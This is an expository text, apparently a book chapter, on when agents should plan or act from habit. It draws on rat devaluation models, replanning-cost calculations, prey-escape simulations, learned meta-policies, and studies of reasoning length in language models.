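The researchers simulated the devaluation experiments on rats. Their simulated animal had to press a lever and then enter a food compartment to get a reward of 1. After either 40 or 240 rewarded trials, they changed the food's value to −1 and tested the animal without giving it any food. After 40 trials, it was still planning, and its preference for the lever disappeared at once. In the longer training, it stopped planning after almost 100 trials, so devaluation after 240 did not immediately change its behaviour. During the test, its average reward fell towards zero, so it gave up less reward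 by spending time planning, and its stored values for the two actions moved closer together. Eventually it started planning again and changed its behaviour.

This model makes a different prediction from Daw, Niv and Dayan's, in which control passes to whichever system is less uncertain. If two levers give equally good foods, their stored values stay close together and exact knowledge remains useful, so the animal in Keramati and colleagues' model keeps planning even after 240 trials. Similarly, when rats could choose between food pellets and sugar solution, their choices stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. One experiment is limited support, but it suggests that how close the options are in value matters as well as the amount of practice.

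The model also shows how a sensible rule for saving effort can stop an agent from adapting. The animal estimates the benefit of planning from its stored values, which don't change when the food is devalued. After 240 trials, planning would have been very useful, but its estimated benefit was still low because the habit system's value estimates, based on the old reward, had little uncertainty. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for cases such as spoken instructions, which change the planning system's information but not the habit system's estimates.

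Hardwick and colleagues' key-pressing experiment, described earlier, gives some support to the assumption that planning is slower. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* reports that people with 4,000 practice trials and people with about 40 no longer differed once they had more than 600 milliseconds to respond.

People under time pressure may not act entirely out of habit. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, participants had at most 600 milliseconds to respond, and a practised sequence sometimes matched their goal and sometimes conflicted with it. The researchers' models suggest that at least half of the participants adjusted the habit's influence to suit the situation. This estimate depends on the models because nobody can observe habit strength directly.

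### How often to reconsider a plan

An agent that has made a plan must also decide how long to follow it before thinking again. Suppose each new plan costs c, the world changes with a small probability h at each step, and an outdated plan then loses ℓ per step until the agent replans. If the agent replans every m steps, the average loss per step is roughly

c/m + hℓm/2

The first term is the time and computation used for planning, spread over m steps. The second is the expected loss from outdated plans, which the agent follows for an average of about m/2 steps after a change. The total is smallest at m = √(2c/(hℓ)). With c = ℓ = 1, the agent should replan every 20 steps if h is 0.005 and every 10 steps if h is 0.02. So if the world changes four times as often, the agent should replan twice as often. The same calculation applies when the reward function changes instead of the world, as long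 as the agent uses the current reward function whenever it replans.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans, using Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores by reaching holes that appear and disappear. "Bold" agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because reconsidering seldom changed the cautious agents' plans and used up time. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they gave up on lost opportunities sooner. Agents could also do well by reconsidering only when something relevant happened, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared. Watching for such events can take much less time and computation than replanning on a fixed schedule, but it works only if the agent can recognise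 which events matter.

### Prey that plan

The layout of the surroundings also affects whether planning is worthwhile. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated prey that had to cross a grid to safety while a predator chased them. The shortest route took 14 moves.

Prey that planned ran Monte Carlo tree search after every move, using an accurate model of the predator's behaviour. They simulated at most 5,000 states, enough to look about six moves ahead. Prey with habits picked from complete routes that had worked for the planner, favouring those that had earned the most reward. They followed the chosen route to the end, even if the predator stood in the way.

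In open water, planning deeper helped more when the prey could see farther. But habits worked about as well as the deepest planning at every visual range, because successful prey nearly always took similar routes along the edges.

The researchers then simulated land by adding obstacles and measured clutter on a scale from 0 to 0.9. They generated 20 landscapes at each level and tried five starting positions for the predator in each one.

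| Landscape | Clutter | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly open | 0–0.3 | No clear difference in survival |
| Open areas mixed with cover | 0.4–0.6 | Planners survived significantly more often |
| Densely cluttered | 0.7–0.9 | No clear difference in survival |

Dense clutter left few possible routes, so there was little to plan. The mixed landscapes, which resembled savanna, offered many routes, and the best one depended on where the predator went. Prey that planned hid behind obstacles and lured the predator away from their path. When the researchers shortened the prey's visual range in these landscapes, the survival rate of prey that planned fell to about that of prey that relied on habit, since the planners often didn't know where the predator was.

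Mugan and MacIver also modeled prey that followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned when they moved into well-connected ones. In the complex landscapes, their survival did not differ significantly from that of prey that always planned. They could therefore avoid much of the planning by using the layout of the land as an easily computed cue for when to plan.

The case against reactive policies is weaker than these experiments suggest. Habits in the simulation were fixed sequences of moves that ignored where the predator went. A policy that maps observations to actions would respond to the predator without planning, but the researchers didn't test one. The prey and the predator also took turns, so planning didn't give the predator time to get closer. The results show where planning improved the prey's choices when its goal stayed the same, but not whether the improvement was worth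 the delay.

### Learning when to plan

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) counted planning time against the agent. They trained a "meta-policy", a small policy that repeatedly chooses between a reactive policy and a planner with a short, medium or long horizon. In most of their tasks, these horizons were 5, 10 and 15 steps.

Each action takes one unit of time. A plan of k steps takes αk units to compute and k to carry out, so its total reward is −(1 + α)k. With the usual value of α = 0.5, a ten-step plan takes 15 units of time. Planning is worthwhile if the reactive policy would take more than 15 steps to make the same progress, or might get stuck.

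The planner used a perfect model. The reactive policy was a group of four neural networks, which the researchers trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. Its uncertainty served as a signal of when it might do badly. For continuous movements, they measured how much the networks' chosen actions varied. For a choice among separate actions, they averaged the networks' probabilities and calculated the entropy:

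u(s) = −Σⱼ P̄(j) log P̄(j)

Here P̄(j) is the average probability of action j. The score is zero if every network puts all its probability on the same action, and high if the networks favor different actions. It is also high when every network rates the same two actions as equally good, in which case there may be no need to plan.

The meta-policy took as input this uncertainty score, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, with a history of four such observations. Its input excluded the state itself, since an unfamiliar state could make the meta-policy unreliable, just as it did the reactive policy. Reinforcement learning then trained it to make the choices that brought the agent to the goal soonest.

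Labiosa and Hanna tested it on five kinds of task: pushing boxes, finding a key to a locked door, moving a robot arm around obstacles, solving mazes and navigating an open space. They compared it with agents that always reacted or always planned with the same horizon. The table gives average rewards from 30 training runs, each with 300 test episodes. Rewards closer to zero mean less time spent.

| Task | Meta-policy | Always react | Best fixed planner | Meta-policy's choices that were reactive |
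|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 (medium) | 44% |
| Key and door | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 (medium) | 24% |
| Robot arm | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 (long) | 77% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 (long) | 51% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 (short) | 20% |

The meta-policy did best on every task, though it only narrowly beat the best fixed planner on the key-and-door and navigation tasks. Planning badly could be worse than not planning. On the box-pushing task, an agent that always made short plans averaged −306.1, because five steps are often too few to see that a push will trap a box. The researchers didn't compare the meta-policy with a simple rule, such as planning whenever uncertainty passes a threshold, so the results don't show that the agent needed a learned meta-policy.

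Averaged over the five tasks, the meta-policy scored −24.1 with all of its inputs, −36.8 without the uncertainty score, and −43.5 without the history. The history probably lets the agent detect when it is no longer making progress. Removing either of the other inputs made less difference on average, and in some tasks it improved the results.

### What shifts the balance

Labiosa and Hanna then varied the share of tasks the reactive policy had trained on. The meta-policy used the reactive policy roughly in proportion to that share, and it stopped planning altogether when the reactive policy had trained on every task.

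Raising α also reduced planning, even in unfamiliar tasks. A poor action taken immediately can be better than a good one taken late. The mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same as α rose, so the meta-policy seems to have learned when to plan but not how far ahead.

Randomness also favoured reacting. When the researchers made 10% of moves random, or added a comparable disturbance to continuous movements, the share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. At higher noise levels, reactive choices became slightly less common, and short and medium plans slightly more common.

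This result is partly due to the agent carrying out each plan to the end without checking what had happened. A random move early in a 15-step plan could spoil the rest, so noise made long plans less useful. Replanning after every step would avoid this, but at α = 0.5 each new 15-step plan would take 7.5 units of time, far longer than the single step it was for.

All of these tasks rewarded the agent for reaching a goal quickly, and planning was necessary because the layout was unfamiliar. The uncertainty score suits that case because the networks' outputs tend to differ in situations that weren't in their training. The score wouldn't necessarily detect a new reward function in a familiar place. If the agent suddenly had to keep boxes off their targets, these networks would keep selecting the old moves, like the Sokoban network described earlier. Because their outputs would match, the meta-policy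 would have the agent react instead of plan, much as the overtrained animal did in Keramati and colleagues' simulation.

### Longer reasoning in language models

When a language model writes out its reasoning, each extra step takes time and costs money. Results from 2025 suggest that longer reasoning helps with some problems and hurts with others. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues kept a model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" to its text whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 50% to 57%. Aryo Gema and colleagues built tasks on which several leading models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details, which distracted the models more the longer they reasoned.

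The time and computation that reasoning uses can't alone explain such harm. Apart from these, more thinking never lowers the expected value of an ideal agent's choice, because the agent can always keep its original answer. A model does worse after more reasoning only if it misjudges what it has written, for instance by treating an irrelevant number as evidence. On an easy question, it has little to gain from further reasoning but can still make that mistake.

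The same balance appears when models take many actions in a row. In 2025, Davide Paglieri and colleagues tested language model agents in a simulated survival game. Agents that planned only some of the time did better than those that planned before every action and those that never planned. The researchers then trained models to choose when to plan, which improved the models' results.

Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues applied the value of computation directly by training models with a reward for how much their written reasoning helped, minus a penalty for its length. These models wrote 20% to 37% fewer tokens than models using standard methods, with about the same accuracy. Much of the reasoning under standard methods evidently did not change the answers. The experiments used models now well behind the best, so the point at which extra reasoning stops helping has probably moved.

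### Storing the results

An agent that keeps reaching the same conclusion can store it and stop deliberating. Suppose the animal in the four-box maze gets a reward of 1 for choosing the right box, and planning a route reduces that reward by 0.1. Its need stays the same for n trips and then changes. The table shows how much less reward the animal gets per trip, on average, than if it always found the right box without planning.

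| Trips before the need changes | Plans on every trip | Plans once when it feels the need change | Plans after one unrewarded trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.022 |

The value of a stored plan depends on how an agent finds out that the plan is out of date. If the animal can feel its need change, storing the route is always better than planning on every trip. If it learns of the change only by missing a reward, storing is better only when each need lasts for more than 11 trips.

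In a final experiment, Labiosa and Hanna let the reactive policy keep learning from the planner's choices in the box-pushing, key-and-door and maze tasks. At first the meta-policy called the planner in unfamiliar situations, and each call gave the reactive policy's networks new examples to imitate. As the networks became less uncertain, the meta-policy called the planner less often. By the end of training, they had learned enough from the planner that the meta-policy used only the reactive policy.

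That arrangement works as long as the reward function stays the same, since the uncertainty score may not reflect a new goal. An agent that knows its reward function can record the function each stored choice was made for, and plan again when the current one differs. This check takes little computation, but it leads to needless planning after changes that leave the best route the same, such as an increase in hunger.
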